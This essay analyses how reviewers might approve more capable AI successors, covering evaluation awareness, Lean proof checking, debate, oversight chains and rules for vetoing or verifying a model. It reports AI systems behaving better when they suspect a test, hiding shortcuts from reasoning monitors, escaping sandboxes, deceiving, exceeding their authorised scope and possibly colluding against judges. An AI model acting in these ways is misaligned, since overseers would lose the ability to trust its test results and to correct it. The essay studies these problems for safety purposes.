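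A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure how often suspicion affects behaviour by having an AI investigator with interpretability tools examine transcripts of its automated audits. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, internal signals linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for barely estimating whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

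An outside researcher had published a rough answer the day before, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). The test used a task with an obvious way to cheat. Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of attempts. With one added line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and the author calls it very tentative, but the drop is large.

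Similarly, Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding such awareness reduced it.

OpenAI's results complicate this. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correctly describing the test's purpose substantially improved the results, and describing it incorrectly made them substantially worse.

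The two findings may be compatible, because the line added to Fable's task disclosed both that the task was a benchmark and what it measured. If so, a successor that guesses a test's purpose is a bigger problem than one that only suspects it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen's result means that test scores can be too pessimistic as well as too flattering, but this helps a reviewer little unless they know which error a particular score contains.

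Good behaviour then proves less, as a simple example shows. Suppose that one successor in 100 is dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous successors that do not notice it and wrongly fails 1% of the safe ones. If none of the dangerous successors notice the test, a pass lowers the chance that a successor is dangerous from 1% to 0.2%. Now suppose that dangerous successors suspect the test 96% of the time and always behave well when they do. The test then catches only 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2% of them, and a pass barely lowers the chance of danger, from 1% to 0.98%.

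This is close to the worst case, since a dangerous successor might not hide so consistently. More tests also help. If its suspicion varied at random between scenarios, a successor would fail to suspect a test in about two out of 50, and reviewers might see it misbehave in those.

But in that case a low rate of bad behaviour should not reassure reviewers much. A model that breaks the rules in 3.1% of scenarios may be a good one with occasional lapses, or it may misbehave mainly when it does not suspect a test. The 3.1% and the 96% come from different tests, so combining them does not show which is true of Mythos 5.2. Comparing the scenarios in which the model showed no suspicion with the rest would help, although the scenarios that look least like tests may also be the least tempting.

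XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after the hacking incident. But even these two groups, which are closest to the evidence, disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected the evaluation.

Bad behaviour in a test does not lose its value as evidence in the same way. Mythos 5 reasoned that the people it targeted were part of a simulation, but some of them were real, and Järviniemi and colleagues judged its reasons invalid. They recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. Reviewers can therefore learn more from a failure than from a pass, which affects how much they should permit on the basis of a clean record.

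### What else reviewers can rely on

Testers can reduce the problem by suppressing the internal signals that go with awareness of a test and seeing what the model does. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic result in which suppressing one such signal led to moderate increases in misaligned behaviour. The resulting rate was higher than for two earlier Claude models without the intervention, but lower than for a third. This suggests that the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better than it was. The method works only if testers can find the right signals, and suppressing the others they tried had much smaller effects.

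They can also make tests more like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes testing a new model on real conversations from a recent deployment, with identifying details removed. Because the conversations are real, they should be hard to tell from actual use. But they cover the things people trusted an earlier model to do. If a successor is the first model anyone would ask to plan a city's water supply, there are no old conversations about that task to replay.

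Testers would have to compare a successor's behaviour in a test with its behaviour after deployment to find out whether the test is realistic enough, and reviewers do not have that data when they decide. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* makes this point about every current way of measuring evaluation awareness, including those that look inside the model. Monitoring a successor closely after approval would supply the missing data and could limit the damage if the reviewers were wrong. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected.

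Anthropic relies on more than good test behaviour to make its case. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* gives four grounds for thinking it very unlikely that the company's models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. One is the alignment assessment, though the report concedes that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Another is experience with earlier models. The other two concern what Anthropic learned from deliberately designing training processes to produce bad models, and whether the processes it actually used were likely to produce one.

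Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, because incidents in cybersecurity tests made it less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating for the newest model. He also describes the company's marginal risk assessments as "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

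Evidence about training is useful because a model cannot change how people trained it by behaving well in a test. But reviewers were supposed to be able to ignore the engineering, and to judge whether a training process was likely to produce a bad model, they have to understand the process or rely on someone who does. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, other AI systems may be the only ones able to explain it.

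## Relying on proofs and on other AI systems for what people cannot review

Mathematicians have begun to accept long proofs that no person has read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Claude, is 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. Within a day, volunteers had satisfied themselves that the proof was correct, for reasons set out in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

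Alpöge had published a formal proof, so they did not have to follow the argument. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking.

### What people checked in the Riemann proof

Lean is a language for writing out a theorem and every step of its proof so that a small program called the kernel can check the steps, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. If the kernel works properly, it makes no difference whether a proof came from a genius, an AI model or a liar. People need to judge only the statement of the theorem, the axioms behind it and the kernel.

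The statement, which takes up a line or two of Lean, is that wherever the Riemann zeta function equals zero, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of its input is ½. The definitions come from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted them. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), 16 months before the proof appeared. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement in Mathlib.

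This comparison matters because a small error in a statement can make a proof worthless. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such proofs, gives a plausible but false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The guide also reports that OpenAI published Lean code with 290 theorems in October, and that for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed could easily have been misled.

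An author could also cheat by adding the conclusion as an axiom. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

In 2026, people worried about bugs in the checking program itself. AI models had become good at finding such bugs, and Breitner describes a spike in the number found in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people wondered whether an AI model might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, although Breitner has not seen a model try this without being instructed to. Lean's users responded by running several checkers, written independently and in different programming languages. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Sutherland reports that it checked the whole Riemann proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer.

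Sutherland ran these checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This is less circular than it might seem, because anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the checks, and dozens of people compiled the proof themselves.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six checkers accepted it. People are taking longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein used three AI tools to write a 265-page guide to the argument, and the guide's 22 November draft still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove.

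Sometimes experts understand an AI's proof sooner. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) presents a result about the limits of quantum computers, which a start-up's research system found using an unreleased Anthropic model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he believed the proof before he understood it, even though he had helped pose the problem. His reasons were that the proof had a Lean certificate and that other experts had already understood it. A month earlier, in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) had been only "pretty sure" of OpenAI's proof of another famous conjecture. That proof also had a certificate, but apparently nobody had understood it.

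The second reason adds support because a certificate cannot show that the formal statement matches the theorem people care about. Experts who have understood the argument would probably notice a mismatch. But once people have checked that the two match, they can accept the theorem without understanding the proof.

### Why nobody can prove a successor safe

If reviewers had a certificate like this for a successor, they could approve it without knowing how it was built, and an unsafe successor would almost never pass. The obstacle is that there is no accepted formal statement of "this successor is safe", whereas mathematicians could agree on how to state the Riemann hypothesis without having a proof.

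Some theorems are already hard to state. Xena describes a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most exotic ones. These groups at least have exact definitions, whereas a statement of safety would have to define harm and specify how a successor's actions lead to it through computers, markets, laboratories and other people's choices.

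David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a three-part approach to this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

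Proofs appeal to reviewers because they do not depend on how the successor behaves in tests, so evaluation awareness would not weaken them. The builder could let an untrusted AI system write the proof, because a simple program would check it. Finding such proofs looked like a major obstacle in 2024, but the obstacle looks much smaller now that AI models write proofs millions of lines long.

The main objection is that the guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Suppose the successor that planned the city's water supply proves that arsenic will stay below the legal limit. If the world model leaves out the reaction between the water and the rock, the water can be poisonous even though the proof has no errors. Reviewers have to check the chemistry in the model or trust whoever wrote it.

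A defender can reply that reviewers could start with proofs about something smaller than the world, such as a piece of software. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude, under heavy supervision by Breitner, wrote the software con-leche and proved it consistent, which is the property people most need from it. A builder might similarly prove that the software confining a successor lets no data out except through a logged channel. Such proofs would be worth demanding, but they cover only what the rules forbid. In the UK AISI hacking exercise, the testers had deliberately left internet access on, so a proof that the software enforced its rules would not have protected anyone.

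### Trusting a successor one cannot predict

Even a machine that acted only on proofs would have trouble approving its own successor, a problem Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares examined in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). They named it after Vernor Vinge, a novelist who observed how hard it is to write characters more intelligent than their author. If an agent could work out everything its successor would do, the successor would not be more intelligent. The agent therefore has to trust a more intelligent successor on general grounds, much as a chess player can be sure of losing to a computer without predicting its moves.

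In a simple version of the problem, the agent acts only if a set of axioms, T, proves that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. Since it cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, it needs a general principle for every statement φ:

if T proves φ, then φ is true

By Löb's theorem, from 1955, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ. If T could prove that it is reliable about the statement 0 = 1, it would also prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless. The agent can therefore approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, which T can prove reliable, but not one that reasons from T itself. The weaker successor could in turn approve only a successor with still weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Fallenstein and Soares describe partial solutions but no complete one.

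Real AI models are not limited to actions they can prove safe, so the theorem does not prevent anyone from building or approving one. But a similar limit applies to Lean. De Moura explains that the proof about con-leche, which Lean's official kernel checked, assumes that set theory is consistent. Mathematicians accept this assumption because generations of them have used set theory without finding a contradiction. Their trust in the Riemann proof therefore depends partly on the track record of a short list of axioms that has not changed in decades, and a new successor has no such record.

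### Debate between AI systems

When no proof is available, reviewers can ask other AI systems to help them judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate for this purpose in 2018. Two AI models take turns arguing for opposing answers, and a human judge decides which answer the exchange supports.

This could help a judge who could never do the work alone. Suppose a model claims that about a million numbers add up to a certain total, and the total is wrong. Its opponent asks for the subtotals of the first and second halves. If they add up to the claimed total, at least one of them must be wrong, and the opponent picks a wrong one and asks for the subtotals of its two halves. After about 20 rounds, the two models disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up.

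In theory, if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, a judge can use this method to certify answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that even a superhuman AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of these problems, and that theories of oversight should focus on learning instead.

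The example also works only if the opponent can identify which half is wrong. A dishonest model might make an argument so tangled that the other model can detect that there is a mistake but cannot locate it. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments and have designed newer forms of debate to reduce it.

The human judge can make mistakes too. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the judge carries out the check wrongly. If these rates are 30% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 40% of the time and five independent checks at most about 1% of the time. But repeating the checks helps very little if the judge has the same blind spot in each one.

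The newest experiment with human judges gives debate modest support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, which might be the false one, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

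The rise is encouraging, but random guessing would have scored 50%. The five human experiments averaged about a hundred participants each, too few to clearly distinguish 57.6% from guessing. The best result came from combining several judges in a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% but still left about one answer in three wrong.

Debate did not consistently help weaker AI models judge. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, possibly by chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, a second model criticises it, and a weaker model judges. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models.

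In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge checked much less after reading a critique and tended to take the critic's word. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible, and human reviewers given a long AI-written critique could make the same mistake. A single critique also helped about as much as a full debate, so reviewers might not need the rebuttals.

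### A chain in which each model checks the next

Debate has to work across the whole capability gap between the judge and the models, while a chain of reviewers would divide that gap into smaller steps. People approve a first model that they can still judge. That model helps them check a slightly more capable one, which helps check the next, and so on up to the successor. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such a chain would succeed.

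They had models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

G is the overseer's rating at the game and H is the opponent's. The overseer wins half the time if the ratings are equal, and one time in 11 if its rating is 400 points lower.

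Engels and colleagues then estimated how ratings in each game rise with a model's general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots. They used these estimates to calculate how often a chain would succeed if the final model were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability and the chain had whatever number of steps worked best.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
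|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify one secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other three games partly because a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, whereas a random overseer would almost never win the others.

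Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each step. A chain of ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time succeeds only about 60% of the time. But using more steps makes each one smaller and therefore easier. In the calculations, adding steps helped when the game favoured the overseer, and a single step was best when it favoured the opponent.

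Of the four games, Backdoor Code is probably the closest to reviewing a successor's engineering. In that game, greater general ability improved attackers more than overseers, although the stronger attackers mainly wrote more working backdoors and did not hide them better.

The general fall in success as the gap widened is more useful than these percentages, which are not forecasts for today's models. Engels and colleagues used models from early 2025 or before, told them to misbehave, and calculated the results of longer chains from single games. The planted flaws were also often obvious to people.

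Even a small failure rate matters when it applies to every new generation. Engels and colleagues calculate that if each generation has a probability f of escaping oversight for good, the chance that people are still in control falls to one half after log(½)/log(1 − f) generations. With a new generation every six months, this takes a little over three years if f is 10% and about 34 years if f is 1%.

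Companies already use AI to search logs and help with assessments, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. For now, using these protocols to review successors is mostly a plan.

### The case for handing safety work to AI

The safety researcher Josh Clymer goes further and argues that people should prepare to hand most safety research over to AI. He imagines AI agents completing 10,000 research tasks a day, each worth four hours of human work. Someone may still have to press "approve" before each deployment, but Clymer calls that person a rubber stamp, who would not know if the agents were faking safety results.

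His argument compares a handover with keeping people in charge of oversight. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. The agents are at least as skilled at safety work as the human experts they would replace.
2. In tests, they behave at least as safely as those experts.
3. They are not faking, so their behaviour in tests shows how they will behave after the handover.
4. During the work, including when they build successors, they will stay safe at least as reliably as an organisation with human oversight would.
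5. A handover is therefore at least as safe as keeping people in charge.

Clymer expects the first premise to be fairly easy to check, because a company can test agents on the work much as it tests job applicants. The second is harder to check than it looks, because agents that behave well on tasks people can check may lack the judgment for tasks people cannot. One critic compares the agents to a kind and well-behaved musician who is put in charge of the economy and ruins it. The musician was sincerely kind but had never learned the skills the new job required.

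Clymer thinks ruling out faking, the third premise, is the main problem left for people to solve. It has become more pressing now that models often suspect they are being tested. If developers catch a model faking and train it to stop, they may only teach it to hide the signs. Clymer suggests training against one detection method and keeping another out of training to check whether the training worked. This helps if the held-out method can still detect a model that has learned to evade the other, but his critics doubt that developers could tell whether it can.

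For the fourth premise, Clymer compares safety to a ball in a bowl. Each new generation of agents nudges the ball, and if the nudge is small, the agents notice and correct it before the next one. He does not know whether safety works this way, but argues that capable agents could investigate the question as well as people could. If small errors add up instead, the agents might drift without noticing, because each generation would judge the next by its own slightly altered standards.

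He also suggests safeguards that do not require the agents to share human aims. For example, a company could have agents monitor one another, so that many would have to coordinate to misbehave unnoticed. He expects such controls to fail eventually but hopes they will hold long enough for the agents to develop something better.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion only compares two options. If human oversight has already become a rubber stamp, matching its safety is a very low standard. The comparison also leaves out the option of not building the next successor until people can judge it. Clymer's case is therefore strongest for someone who believes that development will continue whatever reviewers decide. It also makes one human approval, the decision to hand over, unusually important. Later approvals would have little effect on safety, and if the agents were faking, people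 might have no chance to reverse the decision.

### Who approves the AI reviewer

People who rely on an AI reviewer have to ask who approved it. If another AI system did, they have to ask who approved that system. The chain can begin with a model that people approved themselves, but they would have based their approval on tests, interviews and audits, with all the weaknesses of that evidence, and every later approval would depend on that first one.

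The harder problem is that an AI reviewer may share the successor's faults. If three reviewers each miss 10% of serious defects and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same defect only once in a thousand cases. If they have the same blind spots, all three will miss the same 10%, and the second and third reviewers will make people more confident without catching anything the first missed. An earlier model that helped build the successor may have introduced a defect because it did not recognise it as one, and would then be poorly suited to finding it.

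Lean's developers faced a version of this problem. A compiler bug could have made con-leche accept a bad proof, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language. De Moura considers it very unlikely that both languages' compilers have the same bug. He can judge this because he knows where the two programs differ, but nobody knows where two large AI models differ, and they may have learned from much of the same text.

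Using models from rival companies should help, but only to a degree, because Järviniemi and colleagues found behaviour similar to Mythos 5's in other companies' models. Carro and colleagues found some benefit from diversity. When similar judges discussed an answer, a correct minority switched to the majority's view more often than an incorrect minority did, while in diverse panels the incorrect minority switched more often. But diversity does not protect against reviewers that cooperate with the successor, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might collaborate to deceive the judge.

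People can limit how much they have to trust an AI reviewer by asking it for objections they can check. If the reviewer reports that a line of code sends data to an outside server, an engineer can read the line without having to trust the reviewer. People can't check a bare statement that the successor is safe in this way, so they can only decide whether to believe it. In the three combinations where criticism helped in the study by Elasky and colleagues, the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. An AI reviewer that reports no faults gives people much less evidence, because it may have missed a fault or chosen not to mention it.

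## Veto on warning signs or positive proof of safety

People learn little when an AI reviewer reports no faults or when the successor may have recognised that it was being tested, but someone must still decide whether it passes. Under a *red-flag veto*, the successor passes unless reviewers find a sign of danger. Under *affirmative verification*, reviewers hold it back until they have positive grounds to think it safe. The two rules give the same result when the successor looks dangerous or when reviewers have good reason to trust it. If reviewers learn nothing either way, the successor passes under the veto but is held back under verification.

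Positive grounds need not amount to a proof. A long record of use in a similar role might count, and so might an audit by a method that has reliably found planted faults. A search that finds no fault counts only if it would probably have found one had it existed, and with a successor, perhaps nobody knows whether it would have.

Existing company rules mix the two approaches. Google DeepMind's 2025 rules required positive proof of safety, in the form of an adequate safety case, but only for models above a critical capability level. A model that exceeded that level unnoticed would have passed without a safety case, as it would under a veto when no one sees a warning sign.

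### What ignorance does under each rule

Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 successors are unsafe, and that each review ends in one of three ways.

| Result of the review | Safe successors | Unsafe successors |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of danger | 99 | 30 |
| Nothing either way | 7,821 | 69 |
| Positive grounds for safety | 1,980 | 1 |

A red-flag veto blocks only the successors in the top row, so 70 of the 100 unsafe ones pass. Affirmative verification passes only those in the bottom row, which include one unsafe successor. A successor that passes has a 0.7% chance of being unsafe under the veto and a 0.05% chance under verification. However, reviewers using verification hold back four out of five safe successors, compared with one in 100 under the veto.

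The better rule depends on the middle row, where there are about 113 safe successors for every unsafe one. Approving that whole group is worthwhile only if the loss from an unsafe successor is less than 113 times the gain from a safe one. The limit is lower if holding a successor back only delays the gain. If the delay reduces the gain by a tenth and gives reviewers time to identify the unsafe successors, approving the whole group is better only when the loss is less than about 11 times the gain.

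Reviewers who understand less will put more successors in the middle row. If half of the informative results became uninformative, the veto would let through 85 of the 100 unsafe successors, and verification would hold back nine out of ten safe ones. Reviewers who understood nothing would pass everything under the veto and nothing under verification. The break-even loss would fall only from 113 to 99 times the gain, but whoever chose the default would in effect have decided every case in advance.

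When reviewers understand little about a successor, requiring positive proof of safety is the better rule if a mistake could be enormous and irreversible. A veto on warning signs is reasonable when mistakes are small and people can undo them, as with a model that only drafts replies for a person to check.

Defenders of the veto can correctly point out that spotting trouble takes less understanding than confirming safety. A passenger who smells smoke can raise the alarm without knowing how the engine works, which is a good reason to let many people raise alarms. But a passenger who smells nothing has learned very little about the engine, and under a veto the plane may take off as long as nobody raises an alarm.

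The rules also give the builder different incentives. Under a veto, a builder that wants quick approval has no reason to look for trouble, because an uninformative review leads to approval just as a favourable one does. Under affirmative verification, the builder has to produce evidence. Some of it may be designed more to persuade than to inform, but reviewers can at least examine it.

### A judge who can only say no

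One of the earliest arguments for limiting a human approver to a veto appears in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). The paper proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wished to be. The AI would have to predict this, and its programmers might have set up the prediction badly. Yudkowsky therefore considered appointing a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve or veto it, but could not ask for changes.

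Yudkowsky had doubts about giving anyone even this much power. He imagined people from the America of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Many would be horrified, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. He thought any good future must contain something that would horrify people today. A Judge who did not understand the reasons for moral progress could mistake it for a sign of danger.

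Yudkowsky objected to a stronger power because he thought it would be unfair. The programmers have no right to a bigger say than anyone else, and if they could keep adjusting the result until they liked it, they would be choosing the future for everybody. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not", he wrote. But repeated use of an off switch also steers, because whoever rejects one design and tries another is choosing between them. Yudkowsky suggested allowing about three tries, and thought a team that needed more would be incompetent. Choosing among three options gives the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, whereas choosing among sixteen would give them four.

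Yudkowsky gives the Last Judge the narrowest possible power but also requires the Judge to say "Yes" before the AI goes ahead, so the proposal is not a pure red-flag veto. He adds a rough safety rule against trusting anything until one sees that it works better than oneself, which demands positive grounds for trust. A company could give its reviewers a similarly narrow power and separately decide whether the AI goes ahead if they do nothing.

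Yudkowsky defends the off switch partly by saying that stopping leaves humanity no worse off than before. This holds only if nobody else is about to launch something worse. In the same paper, he warns that careless projects could well destroy the world and concedes that continuing might be better than giving up and letting humanity perish.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) calls this kind of review ratification. He imagines first building an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, and asking it what the more powerful AI would do. The oracle could show pictures of the predicted future, give statistics on how many sentient beings would exist and how well they would live, and tell the life stories of a few people picked at random. If the preview showed a ruined world, people could scrap the design and start again.

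Bostrom also sees reasons not to preview the outcome. Rival groups might each accept an impartial procedure while they expected it to vindicate them, then reject it once they saw the result. Sponsors who wanted the AI to act morally might back out when they saw what they would have to give up. People who could reject every outcome they disliked might end up with a future fitted too closely to their present tastes. On balance, he thinks it prudent to use a preview if one is available, but he would give the reviewer only a simple veto, usable a few times before the project is aborted. The veto is meant to prevent catastrophe, and he thinks people can do that without getting every detail right.

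The preview is only as good as the oracle, though. A reviewer cannot inspect a whole future, so the oracle must select what to highlight. That requires an accurate model of what people would object to. If the builders failed to give the AI under review such a model, they may have failed to give the oracle one too.

### What happens when the builder tries again

Both proposals require a complete halt after a few refusals. Normally, a company whose successor fails can change it and resubmit it as often as it can afford. Suppose reviewers miss an unsafe candidate one time in ten. Over five independent attempts, the chance that they catch it every time is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so it has a 41% chance of passing. With Yudkowsky's limit of three tries the chance is 27%, and with 22 tries it is about 90%. To keep the overall chance at 10% over five attempts, each review could miss no more than about 2% of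 unsafe candidates.

Affirmative verification also becomes less reliable over repeated attempts, but it starts out more reliable. If reviewers mistakenly find positive grounds for approving an unsafe successor once in 100 reviews, such a successor has about a 5% chance of passing in five attempts.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but the builder usually learns from a refusal what the reviewers noticed. The builder may then remove the cause of the problem, making the successor safer, or remove only the sign, making the problem harder to catch in the next review. If removing signs raised the chance of escaping detection from 10% on the first attempt to 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% on the next four, an unsafe successor would have an 85% chance of passing by the fifth. This can happen without anyone intending it. Engineers who try one change after another and keep whichever version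 passes will tend to select for passing, and hiding a fault may be easier than fixing it.

Real repairs have the opposite effect. Suppose each refusal led the builder to make the successor safe half of the time, and a successor that was still unsafe had a 10% chance of passing each review. The chance that an unsafe one eventually passed would then be about 18%, even with no limit on the number of attempts. Whether refusals lead to repairs therefore matters more than how many refusals the rules allow. If reviewers tell the builder exactly what they found, they make repair easier, but they also make it easier to conceal the problem. Keeping the findings to themselves helps with neither.

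Training can reduce the signs of a problem without fixing the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A reviewer who searched the reasoning for admissions would have reported a large improvement. Google uses the example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

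Training works like a very fast series of submissions and refusals, although no reviewer refused anything in that run. Clymer's advice to keep one detection method out of training therefore also applies to refused successors, and reviewers should retest them with a method that was not used to repair them.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had to decide what to do after a refusal. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions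 without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported what it had done.

This approval gate had real force, since OpenAI gave up a release it had already scheduled. It is less clear which rule the company follows. Talk of a bar suggests that OpenAI requires positive proof of safety, but the reasons it gave were signs of danger, so a veto on warning signs would also have stopped the model. The two rules would differ for a model whose tests show nothing either way, and the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do with one. The comparison with the previous model also sets a modest standard, because matching that model would have shown only that the successor was no worse.

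OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell from the release alone whether the company had removed the deception or only made it harder to detect. The best reassurance would be results from tests that OpenAI did not use to guide the changes.

### A default that changed by law

American chemicals law switched from one rule to the other in 2016. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical. If the agency did not object in time, the company could go ahead.

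The law did not generally require companies to test a new chemical before notifying the EPA, and most did not. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, cites the EPA's estimate that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data. EPA staff filled the gaps with models that predict a chemical's toxicity from its resemblance to others. The agency had taken some action to reduce the risks of about one in ten of the chemicals it had reviewed. That low figure could mean that most new chemicals were harmless, or that the agency did not know enough to object.

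Since June 2016, the EPA has had to make a finding about every new chemical. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can start production. If it finds it has too little information to judge, it must issue an order limiting or forbidding production and use. If the agency misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the finding.

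Reviews became much slower, and a backlog built up within months. The Accountability Office reported in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) that the agency finished less than 10% of reviews within 90 days from 2017 to 2022. The office also blamed poor workforce planning, so the new rule was not the only cause. A much larger share of chemicals than before received restrictions, such as protective equipment for workers, limits on releases into water or required testing. The agency still rarely banned a chemical outright.

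More restrictions do not prove that fewer people fell ill, because many of the harms would take decades to appear and nobody can observe what the same chemicals would have done under the old law. But the change did make a lack of data a reason to attach conditions, whereas before 2016 it had made it easier for a chemical to pass.

Manufacturers complain that slow reviews keep older and more harmful chemicals in use. Delaying an AI model can have a similar effect. Claude Mythos 5.2 left its sandbox far less often in Anthropic's tests than Mythos 5 did, so if those results reflect real use, holding back the newer model would have kept people using a worse one for longer. Reviewers who hold back a successor need to ask what people will use in the meantime, and whether to restrict that too.

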